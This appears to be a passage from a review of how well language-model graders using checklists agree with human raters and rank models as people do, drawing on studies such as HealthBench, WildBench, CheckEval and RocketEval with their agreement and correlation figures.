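| Criterion | Two people | Two graders | Grader and person | Grader–person as a share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the second and third criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the model graders agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. The models seem to have shared a standard that the people didn't hold. Averaging two graders was enough to do as well as a person on task quality, but averaging all five was not enough on the subjective criteria.

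High agreement among graders, as in *OpenBioRQ*, is therefore weak evidence that they judge as people do. The same applies to LexRubric, where replacing the grader Qwen3.6-27B with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5 hardly changed the ranking of 18 models (Kendall correlations of 0.97 to 0.99). The correlation with the experts was lower, at 0.80 on six models.

The people and model graders in the Indian-language study used short rating scales, not checklists, and only one criterion was verifiable. A newer grader, GPT-5.5, also agreed weakly with people. On a separate set of health questions in three of the languages, its ratings of clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. That set pools its human ratings without showing who gave each one, so we can't compare this figure with how well people agreed with each other.

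### Where people disagree

If disagreement among people limits a grader's results, the grader should do better where people agree. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, tested this with the UPHELD dataset. Professional script writers wrote conversations about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or following a recipe, averaging about 11 turns. At each turn, a model wrote its own version of the next line. Five people then rated how closely its content matched the writer's line, as well as its style and whether it was a reasonable reply. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.33.

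A grader also compared the two lines, answering yes or no without a checklist. Subasic and colleagues give its prompts but don't name the model. The grader's accuracy against the most common human rating was 75.5% when only two of the five people chose that rating, 80% when three or four did, and 93% when all five did.

Cases where the human raters were unanimous are also easier to grade, so the grader's better results on them don't show that it was mostly right and the human labels were noisy. UPHELD includes random replies and close paraphrases of the writer's line as controls, and people agreed most on those. Human disagreement also can't have been the only thing that limited the grader's score, because a simple measure of similarity in meaning was compared with the same labels and did better. Its correlation with people's content ratings across UPHELD was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for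 the best version of the grader.

The same grader's scores had a correlation of just 0.13 with people's ratings of reasonableness. People rated well over 80% of the models' replies as reasonable, which left little variation for any measure to predict, so Subasic and colleagues treat these ratings mainly as a sanity check.

Much more is known about disagreement on HealthBench, because OpenAI published individual physicians' verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians. In each case, usually two physicians checked one answer against one checklist item. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were passes, this gives a kappa of somewhat under 0.4.

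Most of the disagreement between physicians depended on the particular combination of conversation, answer and item. A few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain it. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The choice of item accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether an answer passed, but only about 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Medical specialty and answer length also explained little of the disagreement.

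Physicians disagreed more often when a conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when the medicine itself was uncertain but nothing was missing (13.4%). The second rate was almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Physicians apparently find it easier to agree that an answer should admit uncertainty than to agree on what a good answer looks like when they don't know enough about the patient. Benchmark writers can reduce some of this disagreement by adding details to the conversation, although missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

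Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual doctors are inconsistent in their own judgements. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so the data can't be used to measure this. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined borderline slides repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, has a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this mainly to the physicians' disagreement, which they say mechanically limits the achievable score. A rough calculation, which assumes two physicians per case, suggests that the limit is higher than 0.709. With a 77% pass rate and 22.5% disagreement, two physicians compared with each other should score about 0.68, close to the 0.672 reported in *MeditronFO*. A hypothetical grader that matched every unanimous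 verdict and failed every disputed item would score about 0.86, though no real grader could know exactly where physicians will disagree. GPT-4.1 therefore seems about as good as one more physician, with some room for a better grader.

### Two validations compared

LexRubric and MSI-Bench report similar agreement between grader and people, but only MSI-Bench reports a ceiling.

LexRubric is a test of Chinese legal advice and exam questions, with 12,337 checklist items written by legal experts. Its grader, Qwen3.6-27B, judges each item separately. To validate the grader, Chen, Li and colleagues sampled 50 questions and had three legal experts score six models' answers. On average, the grader agreed with an expert on 79.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.589. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so passes and fails were almost evenly split and easy passes didn't inflate the raw percentage.

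The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other, although three independent sets of scores would have been enough to calculate it. Without that figure, a kappa of 0.589 could mean that the grader is about as good as another expert (if the experts agreed on 80% of items) or that it makes far more mistakes than they do (if they agreed on 95%).

Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MSI-Bench*, test voice assistants in conversations with two or three people. One case has a parent ask the assistant to keep a present secret, and later the daughter asks about the package. An item might check that the reply doesn't reveal the gift. The grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges each item separately from a transcript of the conversation and the assistant's reply. For the validation, 11 people recruited online gave 869 verdicts on 216 replies:

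| | LexRubric | MSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Qwen3.6-27B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Human raters | Legal experts | Online workers |
| Grader–human agreement | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| Grader–human kappa | 0.589 | 0.63 |
| Human–human agreement | Not reported | 79.3% |
| Human–human kappa | Not reported | 0.56 |

On MSI-Bench, the grader agreed with human raters slightly more than the raters agreed with each other. Xiong and colleagues conclude that it is statistically indistinguishable from one more human annotator. It was also about as strict as the raters, passing 60.2% of items compared with their 61.9%.

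But the annotators saw the grader's written evidence before they judged the replies. Someone who reads a plausible reason for failing a reply is more likely to fail it, which raises the grader's agreement with people. It may also raise agreement between people, since they read the same evidence. The difference between 0.63 and 0.56 is small enough that this effect could account for it. A fairer test would hide the evidence from at least some of the annotators.

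The annotators' backgrounds also affect agreement. Most people can tell whether an assistant gave away a surprise, but two online workers may disagree because one was in a hurry. Xiong and colleagues used attention checks and excluded four submissions, two for failing the checks and two for being incomplete. This removes the worst submissions, but the remaining workers aren't necessarily experts.

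### A good grader or a vague item?

When human raters seldom agree with each other and a grader agrees with them at the same low rate, the grader may be judging well despite careless raters, or the checklist item may be too vague to have a clear right answer. The agreement figures don't distinguish between these cases.

Pairs of people might agree about 75% of the time on each of two checklist items, yet a grader could agree with them more often on one item than on the other. Suppose the first item is whether a reply includes a phone number. There is a correct verdict, but each rater gets 15% of replies wrong by overlooking or misreading something, so a perfect grader would agree with each rater 85% of the time. The second item is whether a reply is "concise". Half the raters allow 200 words and half allow only 100, and about half the replies fall between the two limits. On those replies,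 the grader will disagree with half the raters whichever verdict it gives, so its average agreement with raters can't exceed about 75%.

Adding raters helps with an item like "includes the phone number", because individual mistakes average out and the majority settles on the right verdict. For an item like "is concise", a larger panel only shows which word limit more raters prefer. Unless the item states a word limit, the score partly reflects the grader's taste.

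If MSI-Bench's grader does agree with people more than they agree with each other, raters can't be evenly split between two readings of every item, as they are with "concise", because then no grader could exceed the human level of agreement. The grader's higher agreement would suggest that annotators made mistakes, but so far the shared evidence explains it equally well.

Researchers can separate the two problems by having raters judge the same replies twice. Raters who change their verdicts are being inconsistent, while those who repeat their verdicts but disagree with one another probably read the item differently. Having raters discuss the disputed replies would also show whether one of them had missed something. Neither LexRubric nor MSI-Bench reports tests like these for its grader validation.

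Clearer questions can raise the ceiling by making human raters agree more often, as InFoBench's yes/no questions did for its experts. But on HealthBench, the choice of criterion explained little of the disagreement between physicians. The two results are compatible because HealthBench's physicians were already using specific yes/no criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas had only 34 of these to compare, so their analysis can't show what would happen with much vaguer ones.

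An average over many checklist items can also hide items on which a grader agrees poorly with human raters. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as graders of replies to users showing signs of psychosis, using seven criteria such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Overall kappa against a human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, it ranged from 0.34 with Kimi to 1.00 with Gemini. A developer who cares most about one criterion needs the kappa for that criterion, and ideally the level of agreement between human raters on it as a ceiling.

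High agreement among human raters shows only that they share a standard, which may not be the quality a benchmark is meant to measure. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six models after reading a description of it that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. Whether the model met their expectations predicted how their impressions of its usefulness and intelligence changed over the session, but the quality of the work they produced did not. GPT-5 scored most of that work, so the quality measure is partly another grader's opinion, and rating a model after using it differs from checking an answer against a list. Still, if everyone had read the same flattering description, their ratings could have agreed closely and been too high, and a grader trained to match them would learn the same error.

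## Do checklist scores rank models as people do?

Developers mostly use benchmark scores to compare models, so the ranking can matter more than any single grade. WildBench, from 2024, is probably the best-known attempt to show that grading with checklists ranks models as people would.

### How WildBench works

To build *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) started with a million conversations between real users and chatbots. They removed conversations that were longer than five turns, toxic, not in English, or near-duplicates. They also dropped tasks that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet all rated as easy. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks and kept 1,024 after human review. One task asks for a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit and the world economy, with references to ancient Indian history.

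The tested model answers only the last message of a stored conversation, as in HealthBench. The conversations here include up to four earlier turns. Over 20% have several turns, but the comparison with human votes doesn't separate these from the rest.

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists, which have 5 to 10 questions each, and people reviewed them. It is easy to verify the word count and Indian references on the essay's checklist, but harder to verify that the language is beautiful. The grader, GPT-4 Turbo, uses the checklist only as a guide, and its prompt includes the instruction "do not limit your assessment to the checklist". WildBench's results are therefore evidence about overall verdicts informed by a checklist, and they may not carry over to scores that simply count the items met.

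WildBench has two measures. For **WB-Score**, the grader gives each answer a mark *S* from 1 to 10, which Lin and colleagues rescale:

S′ = (S − 5) × 2

The rescaling subtracts 5 from each mark and doubles the result, so a 5, treated as borderline acceptable, becomes 0, a 10 stays at 10 and a 1 becomes −8. The leaderboard shows the average multiplied by ten, so GPT-4o's score of 65.3 corresponds to an average mark of about 8.3. The rescaling spreads the models out but can't change their order or any correlation, because it applies the same linear formula to every mark.

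For **WB-Reward**, the grader compares a model's answer with the answers of three baseline models: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. An answer earns 1 if it is much better than the baseline's, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. The final score is the average over all tasks and baselines, multiplied by 100. GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Haiku and 59.3 against Llama, for an average of 35.7.

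Using three baselines takes more work than using one, but a single baseline can be a poor basis for comparing models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that when OpenAI's o3 was the baseline, it beat all the other models on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the other models compare. The ranking can also change with the baseline, because graders sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo had such circular preferences on 4% of prompts when the three models were far apart and 8% when they were similar.

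Because graders tend to favour long answers, WB-Reward also has a length rule. If the winning answer is only slightly better and is more than *K* characters longer than the other, the result becomes a tie. With *K* at 500, a slight win for a 2,600-character answer over a 2,000-character one becomes a tie, but a "much better" verdict stands whatever the length. Lin and colleagues tried several values and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human votes, so they tuned the rule on the same kind of data they used to validate the benchmark. The rule only raised the correlation from 0.973 to 0.976 across 14 models, and left it at 0.984 among the top six.

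### Six models and fourteen

The human votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor writes a prompt and the platform chooses two unnamed models to answer it. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The platform turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

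Lin and colleagues used the ratings for hard English prompts from May 2024. They compared WildBench with two benchmarks that don't use checklists, Arena-Hard (500 prompts from Chatbot Arena) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 mostly simpler instructions). They also tested a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. Only 14 models had all of these scores, and "top" in the headline results means the best six of those.

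| Benchmark | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Kendall, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.912 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.846 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.890 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.818 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.868 |

WB-Reward scores highest in every column. It put only four of the 91 possible pairs of the 14 models in the opposite order to the voters. WB-Score beats the rival benchmarks among the top six models, but across all 14, both versions of AlpacaEval have a higher Pearson correlation.

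Lin and colleagues emphasise the top six because future models will compete with the best ones, which is a sensible reason. They don't list the six, but the six highest-rated of the 14 reproduce their published correlations:

| Model | Arena rating | WB-Reward (no length rule) | WB-Score | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1251 | 34.6 | 64.7 | 82.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1232 | 20.1 | 63.1 | 60.4 |
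| Llama 3 70B | 1213 | 21.0 | 60.4 | 41.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1187 | 7.2 | 55.5 | 46.8 |
| Mistral Large | 1158 | −10.5 | 54.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1144 | −14.6 | 45.7 | 20.6 |

WB-Score ranks the models in the same order as the voters. WB-Reward and Arena-Hard each reverse one pair that includes Llama 3 70B, so they match the voters' order equally well. WB-Reward has a higher correlation (0.984, against 0.909 for Arena-Hard) because Arena-Hard puts GPT-4 Turbo too far ahead and Llama 3 70B too low. GPT-4 Turbo is also the grader, one of the baselines and the top model, which is not ideal.

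Six models are very few for estimating a correlation. Fisher's transformation gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. It converts a correlation *r* into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. With six models the standard error is 0.577, so a 95% interval extends 1.13 either side of *z*. For WB-Reward, *r* = 0.984 gives *z* = 2.41 and an interval from 1.28 to 3.54. Converted back into correlations, that is about 0.86 to 0.998. Arena-Hard's 0.909 gives about 0.37 to 0.99, and WB-Score's 0.955 gives about 0.64 to 0.995. Even these wide intervals assume a random sample of models, which six leading chatbots are not.

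The intervals overlap heavily, but that doesn't settle whether WildBench is better, because the same six models enter both correlations. A lucky or unlucky choice of models affects both, so the difference between them can be estimated more precisely than either one. Williams's test allows for this. On the six models above, it gives *t* ≈ 1.7 with three degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.18. If the two benchmarks tracked the votes equally well, a gap this large would turn up nearly one time in five. Across all 14 models, the p-value is about 0.1. WB-Reward may well be the better benchmark, but the results for these models don't establish that.

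### How bad verdicts can make a good ranking

A grader's random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of tasks and model B on 40%. A grader that picks the better answer 70% of the time, and errs at random, will give A 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the wins. Over 1,024 tasks, it will rank A first more than 99% of the time, even though it gets about 300 individual verdicts wrong.

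Now suppose the grader is biased toward some feature of B's style. It is right on 90% of the tasks where B is better, but on only 70% of those where A is better. Its overall accuracy rises to 78%, yet A now gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46% of the wins. The more accurate grader therefore wrongly ranks B above A, and adding tasks only makes that ranking look more certain.

Fairly weak graders have ranked models much as people do. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compared graders' rankings of nine models with a human ranking. The ranking from Mistral 7B, a small model, had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human one, about as high as GPT-4 Turbo's, even though Mistral 7B's chance-corrected agreement with people on single answers was a moderate 0.66.

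Newer graders don't reliably do as well. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five graders judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that already had a human vote. The answers came from nine models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The graders judged every pair in both orders, without a checklist:

| Grader | Kappa with the votes | Kendall with the human ranking | Model pairs reversed, of 36 |
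|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Haiku's kappa is low, at 0.27, but it put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as the voters did. Sonnet's kappa is only slightly lower, but it reversed three times as many pairs. Kappa on single answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a grader ranks models. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion with 12 older graders in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. The graders best at picking the better of two answers often weren't the best at ranking models.

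Han and Kim also took 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference and measured how many verdicts from each grader were needed to reliably favour the voters' choice. For 22 of the pairs, Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts, often fewer than were needed with human votes. For 8 of the pairs, Opus's verdicts didn't reliably favour the voters' choice even with the largest samples tested, which had up to 100 verdicts. More verdicts don't help when a grader's verdicts consistently favour the other model, as in the example with B's style.

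Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave very similar rankings on WildBench, and they recommended using a single grader to save money. Han and Kim's results suggest that this advice is risky, but WildBench also differs from their study in having checklists and covering a much wider range of models. GPT-6 Luna also ran with its reasoning switched off, which may partly explain its poor performance.

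### What the votes can't settle

Opus 5.5 disagrees with Arena's voters more often than Haiku 4.5 does, but that alone is a weak reason to call it a worse grader, since it is the stronger model. It may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than a casual visitor does. Han and Kim raise this possibility but have no data to test it.

Each of their 4,000 pairs has a single vote, from someone who may have been careless or had unusual taste. When the three cheaper graders all named a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The graders may share a bias, or the voter may have picked the worse answer. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by Arena's team in which twelve graders judged 1,460 pairs from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

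By June 2026, Arena (2026) had collected more than 82 million votes. That is enough to average out careless voting, but it doesn't correct for a preference that most voters share. Many visitors can't tell whether a confident answer about tax law is right, and some will vote for it because it sounds right. In July, Arena (2026) launched a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account, which suggests that its operators also think preference alone isn't enough.

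Chatbot Arena has other problems as a standard for human judgement. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, say it isn't a true gold standard because of its opaque data collection and possible biases. They use its style-adjusted version for lack of a better alternative. Voters have also become harder to please over time, as the title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* implies. That needn't affect the ranking if every model faces the same stricter voters, but it could if voters now look for different qualities. Since July 2026, Arena has also published automatic scores for new models while it waits for votes to accumulate, so anyone validating a grader against it now has to check that the ratings come from people.

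### Newer and closer models

WildBench's correlation with Chatbot Arena was modestly lower in a 2025 check than in the original one from 2024. Lin and colleagues (2024) reported Spearman correlations of 0.94 for WB-Score and 0.97 for WB-Reward. In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rechecked several benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.89 to 0.91 for WildBench, depending on how many models they included. This was slightly below AlpacaEval 2.0 (0.92 to 0.94), but each benchmark had scores for a different set of models, so small differences between benchmarks mean little.

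A correlation of 0.9 is also easier to reach than it sounds. In the smallest of these comparisons, with 15 models, MMLU-Pro reached 0.95, even though it is a multiple-choice knowledge test with no grader or checklist. Good models tend to be good at most things, so almost any sensible test will separate them from bad ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) similarly argues that adding search engines of widely varying quality to a comparison can inflate the ranking correlation even if the grader can't tell the best ones apart.

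Liu and colleagues compared benchmarks' rankings of 23 models with Arena's rankings from April 2025. Every benchmark meant to reflect human preferences correlated less well with Arena than at its release. They think this is because models have become stronger and therefore harder to separate. Arena-Hard had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 0.75. IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, had a higher correlation than either, at 0.92.

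Gao and colleagues tested how agreement with human voters changes when models are close in quality. They counted only pairs of models whose Arena ratings differed by less than a set limit, and left out pairs whose order was uncertain from the human votes. As they lowered the limit, agreement with the voters fell sharply for almost every grader and method. With GPT-4o as the grader on AlpacaEval's prompts, Kendall correlation dropped by 25 points for pairs within about 40 rating points of each other. A 40-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes. In WildBench's top six, neighbouring models were only 14 to 29 points apart, but the correlation also included pairs that are easy to rank, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B.

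The lowest figures come from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who ranked 22 newer models on the second version of Arena-Hard, with DeepSeek-V3 as the grader. Kendall correlation with Arena's ranking averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the baseline model. At the average, about a quarter of model pairs were in the opposite order to Arena's. Comparing every model with every other, without a baseline, gave 0.50, so the choice of baseline isn't the main problem. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, because this version of Arena-Hard consists of difficult technical questions and creative writing, while Arena's visitors ask about a wider range of subjects.

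Benchmark size is another limit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model wins 55% of the prompts on which two models get different results against the baseline, detecting its lead takes 617 such prompts. The two models get the same result on 39% to 55% of prompts, so the benchmark needs between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts in total. WildBench's 1,024 tasks barely reach the low end of that range. Its three baselines help only if they suit the models being compared. A 2026 model would probably beat one of them, Llama 2 70B, on nearly every task, so that baseline would do little to distinguish two such models.

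The 2026 studies show that rankings of newer models are fragile, but none used checklists, so they don't show whether a checklist would help. A developer can collect some human votes to find out which grader suits the task. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used 10% of the votes on six models from Chatbot Arena to estimate the grader's errors and correct the win rates on the other 90%. Where the raw verdicts had distorted the ranking, the correction brought it closer to the voters' ranking.

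## Does a checklist bring the grader closer to people?

Researchers measure what a checklist adds by having the same grader judge the same answers with and without one, then comparing both sets of grades with human ones. In a small test of this kind in WildBench, Lin and colleagues deleted the checklist from the prompt for WB-Score, a mark from 1 to 10, and the score's Pearson correlation with Chatbot Arena's ratings fell from 0.925 to 0.905. But their main table gives 0.940 for the same score with checklists, and the published results for the 14 models in that table also give 0.940. The 0.925 may come from a different set of models, or it may be a mistake, since the same table gives 0.925 for Arena-Hard.

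A gain of 0.02 is small, and one comparison on so few models is weak evidence for it. Larger studies compare the grades answer by answer.

### Agreement among graders, and agreement with people

Lee and colleagues tested CheckEval on two datasets that already had human ratings. SummEval contains news article summaries rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat contains conversational replies rated for qualities such as naturalness and engagingness. For each quality, people wrote three to five yes/no questions, which GPT-4o expanded to between 20 and 35. The score is the share of questions answered yes. The main rival method, G-Eval, has the grader follow written evaluation steps and then give one mark on a short scale.

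Twelve graders used both methods, from models with 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o:

| Measure | Dataset | G-Eval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among graders (Krippendorff's alpha) | SummEval | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| | Topical-Chat | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Agreement among graders (Fleiss' kappa) | SummEval | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| | Topical-Chat | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with people (Spearman, average) | SummEval | 0.40 | 0.48 |
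| | Topical-Chat | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Alpha and Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. Lee and colleagues report that agreement among graders rose by 0.45, which matches the average rise in alpha across their groups of graders, such as large models and GPT models. The rise in kappa is smaller, at 0.29 on SummEval and 0.11 on Topical-Chat.

The kappas are probably safer to rely on, because something seems to be wrong with the alphas for G-Eval. With only two categories, the two measures should be almost identical, as they are for CheckEval's yes/no answers. Lee and colleagues also converted G-Eval's marks into two categories, high and low, but on Topical-Chat the alpha was 0.06 and the kappa was 0.38.

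The yes/no format accounts for about a third of CheckEval's gain over G-Eval on SummEval and about two-fifths on Topical-Chat. Converting G-Eval to that format raised its kappa on SummEval from 0.19 to 0.28, compared with 0.48 for CheckEval. CheckEval's narrower questions presumably account for most of the remaining gain.

Agreement with people rose less. The average Spearman correlation rose by about 0.08 on both datasets, and the average Pearson correlation rose by 0.12 on Topical-Chat, so the overall gain was roughly 0.08 to 0.10. Extra computing time doesn't seem to explain the gain. Lee and colleagues had Mistral-Large mark each reply three times with G-Eval and averaged the marks, but the correlation with people barely changed.

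The checklist mostly helped graders that had used the marking scale badly. On SummEval, GPT-4o's correlation with human judgements rose from 0.32 to 0.50 and Mistral-Small's from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. GPT-4 Turbo's gains on coherence (0.49 to 0.58) and fluency (0.39 to 0.46) were largely offset by losses on consistency (0.65 to 0.62) and relevance (0.51 to 0.42). On Topical-Chat, Mistral-Small's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

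A checklist can lower the correlation partly because people don't always apply the written definition. SummEval defines fluency through faults such as bad formatting and ungrammatical sentences, but its raters often cared more about whether a summary was easy to read. A grader that carefully checks for the listed faults will then score summaries differently from the raters. Checklists can also fail to separate bad texts from worse ones. Lee and colleagues found that poor replies on Topical-Chat often failed nearly every question about groundedness (use of the supplied facts), so they got similarly low scores.

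Lee and colleagues had three annotators score 20 summaries with the same checklists as the graders. The annotators' scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.73 with those of three large graders, and at 0.69 with the original human ratings. The sample is tiny, and the summaries were chosen to vary widely in quality, which makes high correlations easier to reach. Still, some of the gap between grader and human ratings on SummEval probably comes from using different criteria, and a better grader wouldn't fix that part.

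A grader that agrees more closely with people isn't always a better grader. In one Topical-Chat conversation, the speakers discuss a concert by the band Creed that was so bad that four concertgoers sued. The reply includes the words "I think it was really cool". People gave the reply full marks for naturalness, it got a yes on seven of the eight checklist questions, and G-Eval gave it 2 out of 5. Lee and colleagues present this as a success for the checklist, but a reader who had followed the conversation might agree more with G-Eval's low score.

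### What a small grader gains

The largest gains come from small models. Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *RocketEval*, had GPT-4o write 5 to 10 questions for each prompt, then had much smaller models answer them. The small grader judges each question in a separate call and doesn't give a plain yes or no. Wei and colleagues take the probabilities the model assigns to the two words and calculate:

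item score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the item scores 0.75. An uncertain verdict therefore counts less than a confident one. The answer's score is the average over all items.

They compared the results with MT-Bench's human votes, counting ties. On this measure, people agree with each other 64.7% of the time, and GPT-4o without a checklist agrees with them 66.6% of the time (chance is 33%). To test whether any checklist would work, they also used the same six general questions for every answer, one for each quality named in MT-Bench's grading prompt, such as relevance and depth.

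| Grader | Holistic mark | Six general questions | Questions for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.7% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

Checklist questions written for each prompt brought Llama-3-8B close to the human level, while general questions made it do worse than it did with no checklist. Splitting a judgement into parts apparently doesn't help much when each part is as vague as "is it accurate?". Llama-3.2-1B gained almost nothing from either kind of checklist, so a model can also be too weak to use one.

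A good checklist question can also give the grader knowledge from the model that wrote it. One WildBench prompt asks for the stresses in a pressurised cylinder, and a checklist item supplies the correct value of 375 MPa. A small grader that couldn't calculate this value can still look for it in the answer. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues gave small models GPT-4o's written analysis of an answer and had them add only the mark. Qwen2-7B's agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no part in the analysis, rose from 45% to 60%, about the same as GPT-4o's agreement with Sonnet. But if GPT-4o gets the stress wrong, every grader that uses its checklist will check answers against the wrong value.

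Borrowed knowledge may not fully explain this, because Wei and colleagues' prompt for holistic marks on MT-Bench also has a place for a reference answer. Looking for one stated value at a time may be easier than comparing two whole answers.

For ranking models, the choice of questions mattered less. Llama-3-8B's ranking of 12 models on WildBench had a Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 0.92 when it gave holistic marks, 0.97 when it used the six general questions and 0.98 when it used questions specific to each prompt. The WildBench grading prompt used for holistic marks already included a checklist as a guide, so this comparison mainly shows the effect of counting items instead of giving one mark. Wei and colleagues also ran two larger graders, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B, but only with holistic marks, so their results don't show what item-by-item grading does for a strong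 grader.

### Six kinds of checklist and eight graders

When Cook and colleagues introduced TICK in 2024, they reported that its checklists, of two to eight questions each, improved the grader's correlation with people. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested TICK's prompt, without its examples, alongside five others. GPT-4o wrote all the checklists:

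- **Baseline:** precise questions about the clear requirements of the prompt.
- **Specify:** the same, but with likely answers in mind, as in "Did the response simplify the derivative correctly to 4x + 5?"
- **Short:** half as many questions as the baseline.
- **Long:** one and a half times as many.
- **Self-refine:** GPT-4o criticises its baseline list and rewrites it.
- **TICK.**

The graders were GPT-4o and seven openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They chose the better answer in 885 pairs from LLMBar, a dataset that includes pairs designed to mislead graders, and scored 250 InFoBench answers from 1 to 5.

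Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a checklist helps only when the grader is unsure. To measure uncertainty, they had each grader judge everything ten times without a checklist, with each pair of answers presented five times in each order. If seven verdicts favoured answer A and three favoured B, the inconsistency was 3. When the grader gave marks instead, the inconsistency was the standard deviation of the ten marks. They then applied the checklist only to cases above a chosen level of inconsistency, and compared the results with using it for every case or for none.

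Eight graders and six kinds of checklist make 48 combinations. In the pairwise task, selective use brought a statistically significant gain in 20 of them: all six each for GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B, five for Qwen2.5-7B, three for Qwen2.5-32B and none for the other four graders. In the marking task, no combination showed a significant gain.

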